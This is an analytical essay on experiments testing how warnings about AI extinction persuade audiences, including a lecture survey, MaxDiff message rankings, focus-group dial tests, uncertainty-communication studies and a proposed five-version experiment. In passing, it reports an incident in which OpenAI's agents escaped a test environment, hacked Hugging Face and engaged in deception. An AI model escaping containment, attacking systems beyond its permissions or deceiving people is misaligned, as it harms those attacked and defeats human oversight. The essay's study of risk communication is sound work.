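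People who choose to attend a talk about the end of humanity are unusual. The Harvard audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, ten times the median that AI Impacts found among researchers for the question without the "unimpeded" assumption. Such people may be more open to Soares's argument than the public, or have less room to raise their estimates. A control group could show that the talk changed the minds of people who attend such talks, but not how it would affect people who don't.

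Drop-out can inflate the shift. Suppose 100 people attend a talk, of whom 60 put the risk at 60% and 40 put it at 20%. The average is 44%. Nobody changes their mind, but 20 of the sceptics get bored and leave. The average among the remaining 80 people is

(60 × 60% + 20 × 20%) / 80 = 50%

and the talk seems to have raised estimates by 6 points.

Kestin and Soares avoided this mistake by comparing the same 89 people before and after, whose estimates rose by an average of 6.4 points. But 129 people had answered the first survey, and the 40 who skipped the second may have been harder to persuade. If those 40 would have kept the same estimates, the average rise among all 129 was about 4.4 points (89 × 6.4 / 129). If their estimates would have fallen by 5 points, it was about 2.9. Their estimates would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise, which is unlikely, given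 that only 6 of the 89 lowered theirs. Another 24 people answered only the second survey, which suggests that much of the missing data came from people who arrived late or didn't bother to fill in a survey.

Demand effects are harder to rule out. The audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who clearly wanted them to worry. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure but point out that the survey was anonymous. They also argue that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that beliefs really changed. But someone who wanted to please the speaker could easily have reported both a higher estimate and more confidence in it.

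Research on demand effects is fairly reassuring. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from recent studies that the effects' potential impact is limited and that good design can usually deal with them. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, based on more than 12,000 participants, argues that online survey experiments are robust to them. These findings are less reassuring for a survey taken in a lecture hall with the author on stage and no control group.

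Asking the same question twice does not seem to be the main problem. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) randomly varied whether 13,163 Americans answered a question only after a message or both before and after it. Asking twice made the measured effects slightly smaller, perhaps because people like to be consistent. But those experiments all compared a treatment with a control condition, and neither the Harvard survey nor the Existential Risk Observatory's studies had a group that saw no warning.

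Extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time, an effect called regression to the mean. It can mislead researchers who choose people because of their extreme answers. A campaigner who showed a film only to people who had answered below 5% would probably see their average rise, even if the film had nothing to do with AI. Kestin and Soares did not choose people by their answers. If random variation had still driven the changes, people who started low should have tended to rise and people who started high to fall, but starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved.

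## Advocacy tests by Seismic and Engagious

The people at the Harvard talk had chosen to attend an hour-long talk about the end of humanity. Campaigners mostly need to reach people who wouldn't, and two projects looked for messages that might persuade them. The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations had Americans choose between short messages about AI, and extinction ranked last. Engagious, a commercial message-testing firm, played scripts to small groups of conservatives and liberals. It found that participants considered catastrophe believable once the script described a real incident.

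### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

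They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random. The respondent chose the most compelling of the four and the least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A message that people chose as most compelling 1,100 times and as least compelling 700 times would score (1,100 − 700) / 3,540, or about +0.11. A message that people chose equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

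In the Zurich experiments, participants gave a catastrophe for humanity and job losses similar ratings for impact. MaxDiff solves this problem by making people pick the best and worst messages, so they can't give every message a high score.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction got modest scores. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk messages scored lowest.

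Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the worst "across all demographics". The theme of weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

### What a low score means

MaxDiff scores are relative. The scores of the 18 messages always average zero, so some must be negative even if every message would move people to act. Suppose a jobs message raises the share of readers who sign a petition by 12 points and an extinction message raises it by 6. People who compare the two will keep choosing the jobs message, so the extinction message will look like a failure even though it works. One message would also rank first even if none of them raised signatures.

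The ranking also depends on people's guesses about what would make them act. AI Impacts' survey gives reason for caution, since its respondents rated an argument about AI-made music more compelling than most of the arguments about the fate of humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar gap in their own focus groups, where participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore be one that people worry about without taking political action.

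*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a British preregistered randomized trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 adults in March 2026. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index from 0 to 100, but jobs scored only 58 and relationship harms 38. Environmental harms scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the most mobilizing one. If so, the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

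The trial strengthens the case that extinction is a poor theme for getting people to act, because it used a different method in a different country. It also weakens the case that jobs are a good theme. The ranking of the other themes depends partly on which ones researchers include. Clearer Thinking had people rate 16 concerns about AI, and the ratings for misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were well above the rest. None of these three was among the six themes in the American test.

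Sample size is not the main statistical weakness. With about 3,540 showings, chance alone would usually shift a message's score by no more than 0.02 or so in either direction. But three messages are a small sample of everything a campaigner could write about extinction, and more respondents would not help with that. Suppose messages on the same theme typically differ from one another by 0.15 (one standard deviation). The standard error of the gap between two themes would then be

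0.15 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.12

even if a million people took part. A gap of 0.2 between two themes could easily come from one badly written message.

One of the three mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, the average was about zero. The result for existential risk is harder to attribute to one bad message because the Social Change Lab trial found the same thing with different texts.

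The team varied each message's theme and what they call its tactic, such as stressing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling an emotional story. They found that theme mattered more. They did not vary whether a message said that AI "will" or "could" destroy humanity. The three existential-risk messages differed in tactic, so even if they also differed in certainty, the test can't separate the two effects. Campaigners therefore can't use it to decide how certain to sound about extinction.

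The organisations also have a stake in the answer. Seismic studies which audiences campaigners could mobilize on AI, and the paper recommends campaigns on everyday harms, so its strategy would have been undermined if messages about extinction had tested best. However, the team considers catastrophic AI risk real and writes that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act. They found that most people respond differently to such warnings, which is at least not what their own experience would have led them to expect.

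### Three explanations for the poor result

Trippenbach and colleagues think people resist extinction warnings because they avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. The evidence for each reason comes from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI. The ranking of the six themes provides a rough check on this explanation.

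**Avoidance of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of death defend themselves by avoiding or rejecting the message and holding on more tightly to their existing views. If this were the main problem, weapons of mass destruction should have done about as badly as extinction, since both are about mass death. They did better than three other themes. The children theme is awkward for the theory too, because participants in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. (The theory is mainly about one's own death, so a parent's fear for a child may work differently.)

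The paper also lists *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilized the public. It explains this exception by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. That explanation is reasonable, but it relies on viewers' familiarity with the danger. If a film about nuclear annihilation can mobilize people who find it realistic, the thought of death does not by itself make a warning fail.

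Something that doubles every six months becomes 64 times as large in three years, but a person who expects the same absolute increase every six months would predict that it becomes only 7 times as large. Someone who makes this mistake about AI may find a story about rapidly self-improving machines unrealistic. This could explain why people think a catastrophe is far away, which was a common objection to the CAIS statement in Rethink Priorities' survey. But jobs ranked first, even though the same mistake should also lead people to underestimate how many jobs AI will soon be able to do.

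**Lack of personal reference.** People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. This explanation fits the ranking best, since most people have a job or know a child, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The third-place ranking of weapons of mass destruction is harder to explain, as few Americans have experienced those either. The team suggests that worries about global security raised the scores. If so, a danger in the news can feel real to people who have never experienced it.

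After this check, the most plausible explanation is that extinction by AI seemed unreal to people in October 2025. A campaigner could address this impression much more easily than an inborn aversion to thoughts of death.

### Will people dismiss "everyone dies"?

The paper applies its theory to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It predicts that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention because it is bold, but that most of the public will then actively dismiss it. It adds in a footnote that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message of existential risk.

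The team didn't test this prediction. A low MaxDiff score shows that people preferred other messages, not that they rejected this one. The closest evidence is the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, in which none of the newcomers to the subject lowered their estimates. Although the audience was unusual, the result shows that people unfamiliar with the argument don't always reject it.

The paper also argues from history, saying that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement and that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low apart from a peak around the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide. These figures are weak evidence about persuasion, since people search for a news story because they want to read it. The team also notes that search data does not necessarily predict lasting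 mobilization.

Evidence on how worried people were is no firmer. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60%, citing Seismic's 2025 five-country survey among others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing Seismic's survey of the same five countries. The two figures may come from different questions, but a campaigner who read only one of these texts would think the trend was more settled than it is.

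The claim that extinction warnings attract little interest is now outdated. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), Coxon's resignation post drew more than 150 million views, and its readers included lawmakers who had largely avoided regulating AI. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the data analyst David Shor, who found that the salience of AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

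None of this supports the categorical claim. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, and his post was newsworthy in a way that a campaign slogan isn't because he had just given up his job over the issue. The post also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The same article reports that the book directly persuaded one member of Congress, Greg Casar, and that later events prepared others to listen. Persuading one person does not refute a claim about most people, but the September reaction makes it hard to argue that the public can't engage with extinction at all.

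### Two rounds of dial tests

Engagious tried to make AI catastrophe believable by changing the reasons a script gave for it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, so one group can include people from different parts of the country.

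The first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026. The script told participants that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Before the second round, held on 13 and 20 August, the full extent of the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face became public. OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment, hacked Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

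The script that Engagious now recommends has four steps:

1. It starts with present problems, namely jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. It tells the story of the Hugging Face incident as an emerging problem.
3. It moves on to future problems: people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. It proposes specific government measures.

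*UK Compass*, a British study that dial-tested five policy messages, supports the last step. Its strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done.

### Why the two rounds are not an experiment

Engagious changed several things between the rounds.

| | Round 1 (July) | Round 2 (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | Story of the Hugging Face break-in |
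| Science fiction | No open acknowledgement | Script admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood |
| One of the present harms | "AI is making people dumber" | "AI is dehumanizing" |

Any of these changes could have helped. A speaker who admits that a story sounds like science fiction may seem more reasonable. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The argument about dehumanization scored much better than the one it replaced, partly because AI users did not feel that AI was making them dumber. People who agree with the start of a script may be more willing to believe the rest.

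The participants were presumably different too, and at least two weeks of news had come out between the rounds. Most people in the second round had not heard of the break-in, so earlier coverage of it probably doesn't explain their reaction, but they may have heard other bad news about AI. Reuters' *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks* reports that the public has grown especially alarmed since July.

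Engagious gives no group sizes in its memo, and it doesn't publish the full scripts or dial scores or say who paid for the research. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump* (2026) describes another Engagious project, in which two groups had 12 voters in total, and warns that the numbers were not statistically significant. If the AI groups were about as large, each round included roughly 12 conservatives, and a yes/no question could reliably detect only a jump of about 57 percentage points or more. A dozen people can't show how far a script would move conservatives in general, though dials record much more than one yes or no, and a focus group can reveal why people object to a sentence.

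Engagious could have isolated the effect of the incident by giving half the groups the executives' warnings instead and keeping the rest of the August script the same. Without that comparison, the finding is a promising hypothesis from people who study voters professionally.

### A real incident as support for a claim

An incident should be more persuasive than an executive's warning, because a warning depends on the speaker's credibility. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate the power of their products may learn nothing about AI from Altman's warning. The break-in is evidence regardless of what that person thinks of OpenAI, and it did little to promote the company.

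Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how large the difference can be:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real / chance of it if the danger is not real)

Suppose Karim and Lena both think there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the danger of AI escaping human control is serious. Lena thinks executives would be twice as likely to give warnings if the danger were serious, so hearing one raises her odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Karim thinks they would say the same thing either way, so he stays at 10%. Both then hear about the break-in, which they consider five times as likely if the danger is serious. Karim rises to 5 to 9, or about 36%, and Lena to 10 to 9, or about 53%.

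Karim's response resembles that of the conservatives in Engagious's groups, though the memo does not establish why they were unmoved in July. They may have suspected the executives' motives, disliked those particular executives, or found the warnings too vague. Suspicion of the executives' motives was in the news by September, when Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings and reported that Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" meant to help China.

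By October, majorities of Republicans in the Data for Progress survey accepted at least a hedged claim, ranging from 54% in Ohio to 60% in Michigan, according to Common Dreams. This fits Engagious's finding, but without earlier answers to the same question from the same states, nobody can tell how much the incident contributed.

The break-in showed that AI agents can escape a test environment and attack a company, which makes it easier to believe that they *could* do something worse. It supports the claim that they *will* kill everyone much less, and even Karim, who was impressed, ended up at 36%. A listener could also conclude that OpenAI had poor security and should fix it. Engagious's recommended script uses the phrase "posing a threat", which is a probabilistic claim, and the firm did not test a categorical version. The tests suggest that a campaigner can make a warning more believable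 by giving better evidence for it, without changing how certain the warning sounds.

### Support for rules among people who do not fear catastrophe

In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were risk tests by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers.

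This may be the memo's most important result for a campaigner who mainly wants these policies. If people already support a kill switch because it seems sensible, frightening them about extinction can add little support. Fear might still make them care more about it when they vote, but the memo has no results on that.

Support for regulation had limits among both conservatives and liberals. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that regulation would work, expecting companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Roniger's dissertation had suggested that believing regulation will work matters even more than fear. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if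 the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI, with promises about health, food and the economy. Participants did not believe many of the claims, and few liked the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious itself describes the arguments as weak, and an industry with a large advertising budget would presumably find better ones, so the case for AI may be harder to beat than it was in this test.

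### Present harms first

Both projects recommend starting with harms that people already recognise, especially to jobs and children. Neither tested the order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Engagious assumed before its research that a script should start with current concerns and use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophe. It reports no script that opened with catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues compared single messages, and the message that performs best on its own is not necessarily the best opening for a longer argument.

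Trippenbach's team and Soares disagree about how to campaign. Trippenbach's team would largely leave extinction out of public campaigns, in the hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that could also protect against a catastrophe. They admit that this might fail, because politicians could respond to a suicide linked to a chatbot with only age limits or parental controls. Soares would add that listeners notice when campaigners describe a milder danger than the one they fear.

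Engagious would introduce catastrophe in the same script, a few minutes after jobs and privacy. Its dial tests are weak evidence that this works, but they cast doubt on the idea that most people can't take the subject seriously. The Seismic and Engagious results may also be compatible. The Seismic test took place nine months before the break-in, when campaigners had no comparable story to tell, and the team's theory implies that a concrete example would make an abstract danger easier to grasp. Someone could check this by repeating the MaxDiff test now with a message about Hugging Face added to the existential-risk theme.

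## Why certainty has not been isolated, and a design that would do it

Even if a message about Hugging Face won a new MaxDiff test, campaigners would not know whether to say that AI "will" destroy humanity or that it "could". To find out, researchers would have to show people texts that differ only in how certain they sound. A brief search of research papers and the web in October 2026 found no such experiment about AI catastrophe. One may still exist, particularly inside a campaign with no reason to publish it.

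### How the existing tests compare

Most of the existing tests set out to answer other questions, so it is no criticism of them that several things changed at once.

| Test | What varied | What else changed | Control group | Outcomes | What follows about certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polls of 2026 | Wording of the question | Sample, sponsor, answer scale | No | Agreement, concern | Weaker claims are easier to accept, which is different from being more persuasive |
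| AI Impacts' survey | Argument | Subject, certainty, quality of writing | Yes, but not subtracted | P(doom), compellingness | No visible pattern; quoting 5% may lower high estimates |
| Field's expert survey | Text | Author, subject, vividness | Baseline article | Agreement with statements about risk | Nothing, with so few experts and so many differences |
| Roniger's dissertation | Emotional tone | Information about safety work | Yes | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions | Nothing, because all three articles hedged |
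| Hoes and Gilardi | Topic of the headlines | Severity | Yes | Capability, likelihood, impact | Nothing, because they did not compare catastrophic headlines with one another |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Article or video | Author, outlet, medium, demands | No | Probability of extinction, concern | The most certain article raised the probability most, but chance could explain it |
| Wilson's pilot | Text | Subject, form | No | Self-reported change | Nothing, because all four texts were hedged or conditional |
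| Kestin and Soares | Nothing (one talk) | Not applicable | No | Probability, confidence, agreement | A nearly categorical case need not put off an audience that chose to hear it |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme and tactic | Severity, familiarity | No | Most and least compelling message | Nothing, though extinction did badly as a theme |
| Engagious | Reason to fear catastrophe | Rest of the script, participants, news | No | Reactions during the script | Better evidence may make a hedged warning believable |

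Certainty is easily confused with severity. "AI will kill everyone" and "AI could do serious harm" differ in both, so if the first does better, the reason may be its severity rather than its certainty. Soares's complaint about SB 1047 concerned severity, so he may be right even if "could kill everyone" works just as well as "will kill everyone".

Differences in topic also make the effect of certainty hard to isolate, as they did in AI Impacts' survey. So do differences in source, because the people who make categorical claims are often different from the people who hedge. A reader who rejects Yudkowsky's article in *Time* may be reacting to Yudkowsky rather than to how certain he sounds.

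A hedged claim can sound more alarming than a certain one. "There is a one in ten chance that your children will be killed" is hedged, but most parents would find it more frightening than "human extinction will occur". Hedging also lengthens a text, often by adding an explanation, which gives readers more reasons to believe the text or more time to get bored.

### Uncertainty experiments in other sciences

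Researchers in other fields have come much closer to varying certainty alone. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group read a single figure, for example that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group read the same figure with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read it with a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

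| Average rating (1–7) | Figure alone | With range | With sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered both kinds of trust, while the range had no significant effect on either. Across the first four experiments combined, the sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range lowered it by 0.15. Doubling the width of the range, or writing "a lot" instead of "somewhat", had no significant further effect. One-word hedges had even less effect, as people who read "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" did not think the number any more uncertain than people who read the number alone.

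These findings don't show that campaigners would be safer saying "a 10% chance" than "could". The damaging sentence drew attention to what the researchers did not know, while "could" is a single word that readers may pass over, as they passed over "estimated". The 10% also differs from the ranges, because replacing "will" with "a 10% chance" changes the claim, while adding a range to an unemployment figure leaves the figure the same.

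*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison in the spring of 2020 with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a sentence about uncertainty. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and the sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

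Their second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to AI because it compared present figures with forecasts. Some participants read that about 555 people a day had died in the past week, and others that about 591 a day would probably die in the coming week. People trusted the forecast about as much as the present figure, and hedging affected trust similarly in both cases. But Kerr and colleagues used real figures to avoid misleading anyone during the pandemic, so the forecast had a different number and a much wider range (371 to 1,081, compared with 439 to 698). This makes the comparison between present and future less well controlled than the others.

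Some kinds of hedge may even increase trust. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* describes the "confidence heuristic", the common finding that people are most persuasive when they sound sure. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues found an exception in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019). According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), they randomly assigned 1,174 Americans to read an estimate that the sea would rise about 4 feet in the next century, either alone, with a worst case, or with both a best case (1 foot) and a worst case (7 feet). The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher with both cases than with the single estimate. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust. People who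 saw both cases also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem.

Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. Adding this statement erased the gain and left the share with high trust 4.9 points lower than for the single estimate. Howe and colleagues call this kind of unpredictability irreducible uncertainty, because nobody can put limits on it. But the statement also added a danger, so uncertainty may not be the only reason trust fell. The estimates are also rough. Six equal groups would have had about 196 people each, and with shares near 50%, a comparison of two such groups can reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more.

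In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect of hedging on trust in the source. Of the 28, 23 had null results individually. They also noticed that some control texts presented the finding as certain, while others just didn't mention uncertainty. Researchers testing messages about AI have to choose between these two kinds of control text too, because a campaigner who says "AI will kill everyone, and there is no doubt about it" is asserting certainty as well as leaving out a hedge.

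The effect of a hedge may depend on the reason given for it. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting a lack of consensus made attitudes slightly less favorable, by 0.12 standard deviations. AI researchers disagree widely about extinction, so "experts are divided" might weaken a warning more than "nobody knows for sure".

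An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions. In older studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, tested with evidence about vaccines and extreme weather. Hedging made people trust evidence less when it agreed with their beliefs and more when it contradicted them. If the same is true of AI, hedging a warning would make sceptics trust it more and people who are already worried trust it less.

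The benefit of hedging may appear only when somebody contradicts the message. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a confident version that put the vaccine's effectiveness at 60%, and the other read an uncertain version that put it at 50–70%. The groups trusted the speaker equally at first. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust in the speaker and willingness to get vaccinated each fell 0.34 standard deviations further in the group that had read the confident version.

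The two announcements differed in more than certainty, though. The confident one had 59 words. The uncertain one had 88, because in it the speaker also explained why the estimate was imprecise and called the vaccine the best available option. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues came to a similar conclusion from an 800-person experiment about a vaccine and heart inflammation.

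Hedging can also do damage. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), an article in *Science*, concludes that messages framed around uncertainty raised doubts about vaccines and lowered people's intentions to get them. This would not necessarily happen with AI, because uncertainty about whether a vaccine is safe could worry people, while uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous could reassure them.

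### Why these results may not apply to AI catastrophe

None of these experiments tested claims about an unprecedented danger. People are used to unemployment statistics, and Kerr and colleagues' forecast covered only one week ahead, so anyone could soon check it. AI destroying humanity would be unprecedented, and many readers have little besides the speaker's manner to help them judge how seriously to take a warning about it. Certainty might therefore help or hurt a warning about AI more than it would a statistic.

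The sea-level result is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because it depends on credible limits. A campaigner could truthfully report that most experts' answers lie between 0% and 70%, but most readers would probably take that to mean that nobody knows. The report would then be closer to the storm-surge statement than to "1 foot to 7 feet".

van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that they tested measurable facts and did not study emotionally charged topics such as cancer. The speakers in this research are also usually scientists or officials, and the main outcome is trust. Campaigners want people to act, and their audience knows that they have a cause. A hedge that sounds honest from a government statistician may sound like a retreat from a campaigner.

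### One text in five versions

To isolate certainty, a researcher could write one text of about 150 words and change only its central claim.

| Version | Central claim |
|---|---|
| Will | Humanity will go extinct because of superhuman AI. |
| Could | Humanity could go extinct because of superhuman AI. |
| 10% chance | There is a 10% chance that humanity will go extinct because of superhuman AI. |
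| If built, will | If anyone builds superhuman AI, humanity will go extinct because of it. |
| If built, could | If anyone builds superhuman AI, humanity could go extinct because of it. |

Starting the claim with "humanity" makes it a forecast. "Superhuman AI will cause human extinction" sounds more natural, but readers could take it as a claim about what such an AI would do if it ever existed. The longest claim is only six words longer than the shortest, which hardly matters in a text of 150 words.

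The message should state the claim in its headline and repeat it in its last sentence, since readers easily miss one-word hedges. At the end of the survey, the researchers should ask how certain the writer seemed. If people who read "will" and people who read "could" give the same answer, the experiment has failed to vary certainty.

Everything else in the text would stay the same, including the reasons for worry and the source, an unnamed AI safety researcher. This attribution is honest as long as some real researcher holds each view. The 10% version is easy to defend, because Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. A named speaker would be more realistic, but one person couldn't sincerely say both that extinction will happen and that it has a 10% chance.

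A sixth group would read an irrelevant text of the same length. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large American experiment on trust in climate scientists, includes three control texts, about neckties, baseball and dances, in case one of them affects the answers. An AI experiment could also use several control texts.

Participants would state their P(doom) about a week before reading, to limit demand effects. They would also estimate its two parts, the chance that anyone builds superhuman AI and the chance of extinction if someone does, because the conditional versions might change only the second. The researchers could then check whether "10% chance" moves both higher and lower estimates towards 10%, compared with the control group. They could also check whether hedging makes the message more persuasive to sceptics and less persuasive to people who are already worried, as the vaccine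 and weather experiments suggest.

After reading the text, half of each group, chosen at random, would read a short reply from a computer scientist who thinks the danger is speculative. Real audiences hear such replies, and Batteux and colleagues found a difference in trust only after people had read conflicting information. The reply should criticise the reasons for worry, which are the same in every version. Opponents would probably also ridicule the word "will", but testing that would need a separate experiment, because such a reply would make no sense to people who had read "could".

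Everyone would then rate their concern about AI and say whether they support an international treaty against building superhuman AI. People who had read a warning would also rate the credibility of the text and of its writer. To measure whether people would act at a cost to themselves, the study could give each participant a $2 bonus and let them decide how much of it to give to a group that campaigns on AI risk. The climate researchers plan a similar measure, in which participants will divide real money between themselves and the American Meteorological Society.

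Participants would answer the same questions again about four weeks later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* argues that researchers should assess both short-term and long-term responses to uncertainty. The climate researchers plan to re-interview only the control group and the five groups with the strongest effects, after about a week. This saves money, but regression to the mean would tend to shrink the strongest effects even if nobody forgot anything. An AI experiment should invite everyone back, because a version with a weak initial effect might have the most lasting one.

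### How many people the experiment needs

Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% support requires about 1,470 people per group, or about 8,800 across six groups. If 30% of participants dropped out before the last interview, the researchers would have to recruit about 12,600.

That is enough for one comparison, but six groups form 15 pairs, and the chance of at least one false positive among them is more than a third. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Here, that raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 2.94 and the total sample to about 16,000. The researchers could keep the sample smaller by naming a few comparisons in advance, such as "will" against "could", "could" against "10% chance", and "will" against "if built, will".

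Combining groups also reduces the number of participants needed. Comparing both "will" groups with both "could" groups puts about 2,940 people on each side, enough to reliably detect a gap of 3.5 points. Combining them makes sense only if certainty has a similar effect with and without the condition.

More participants cannot make up for using a single text, just as they could not make up for Seismic's three messages per theme. The researchers could write twelve texts with different arguments and produce all five versions of each, so that every argument appears equally often with "will" and with "could". Suppose the gap between "will" and "could" varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then

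standard error of the average gap = √(3² / number of texts + sampling error²)

Reliably detecting a 5-point gap requires a standard error of no more than 5 / 2.8, or about 1.8 points. With one text, the variation between texts alone contributes 3 points, which exceeds that limit. With twelve texts, it contributes about 0.9 points, and about 1,900 people per group are enough.

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed in all |
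|---|---|
| A 5-point gap in one comparison | 8,800 |
| A 5-point gap, with twelve texts per version | 11,500 |
| A 5-point gap, correcting for 3 planned comparisons | 11,700 |
| A 5-point gap, correcting for all 15 pairs | 16,000 |
| Whether the reply costs one version 5 points more than another | 35,000 |
| A 2-point gap in one comparison | 56,000 |

The last row is discouraging because a 2-point gap may be more realistic. If the whole text raises support for a treaty by only 5 points, changing one word in it is unlikely to add another 5. The researchers could reduce the required sample by also asking about the treaty before people read the text. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one cuts the sample roughly in half, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

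### Results that would favour each side

Campaigners who favor blunt claims would have the better case if the "will" message increased treaty support and donations more than the "could" message, and if that advantage held both among people who had read the reply and four weeks later. Their case would be weaker if the "will" message did better only at raising concern.

The case for hedging would be strong if "could" matched "will" on support and donations and people found it more credible. If "will" did better at first but lost its lead after the reply, the choice would depend on the setting. A campaigner might say "will" in an advertisement that nobody will answer and "could" in a televised debate.

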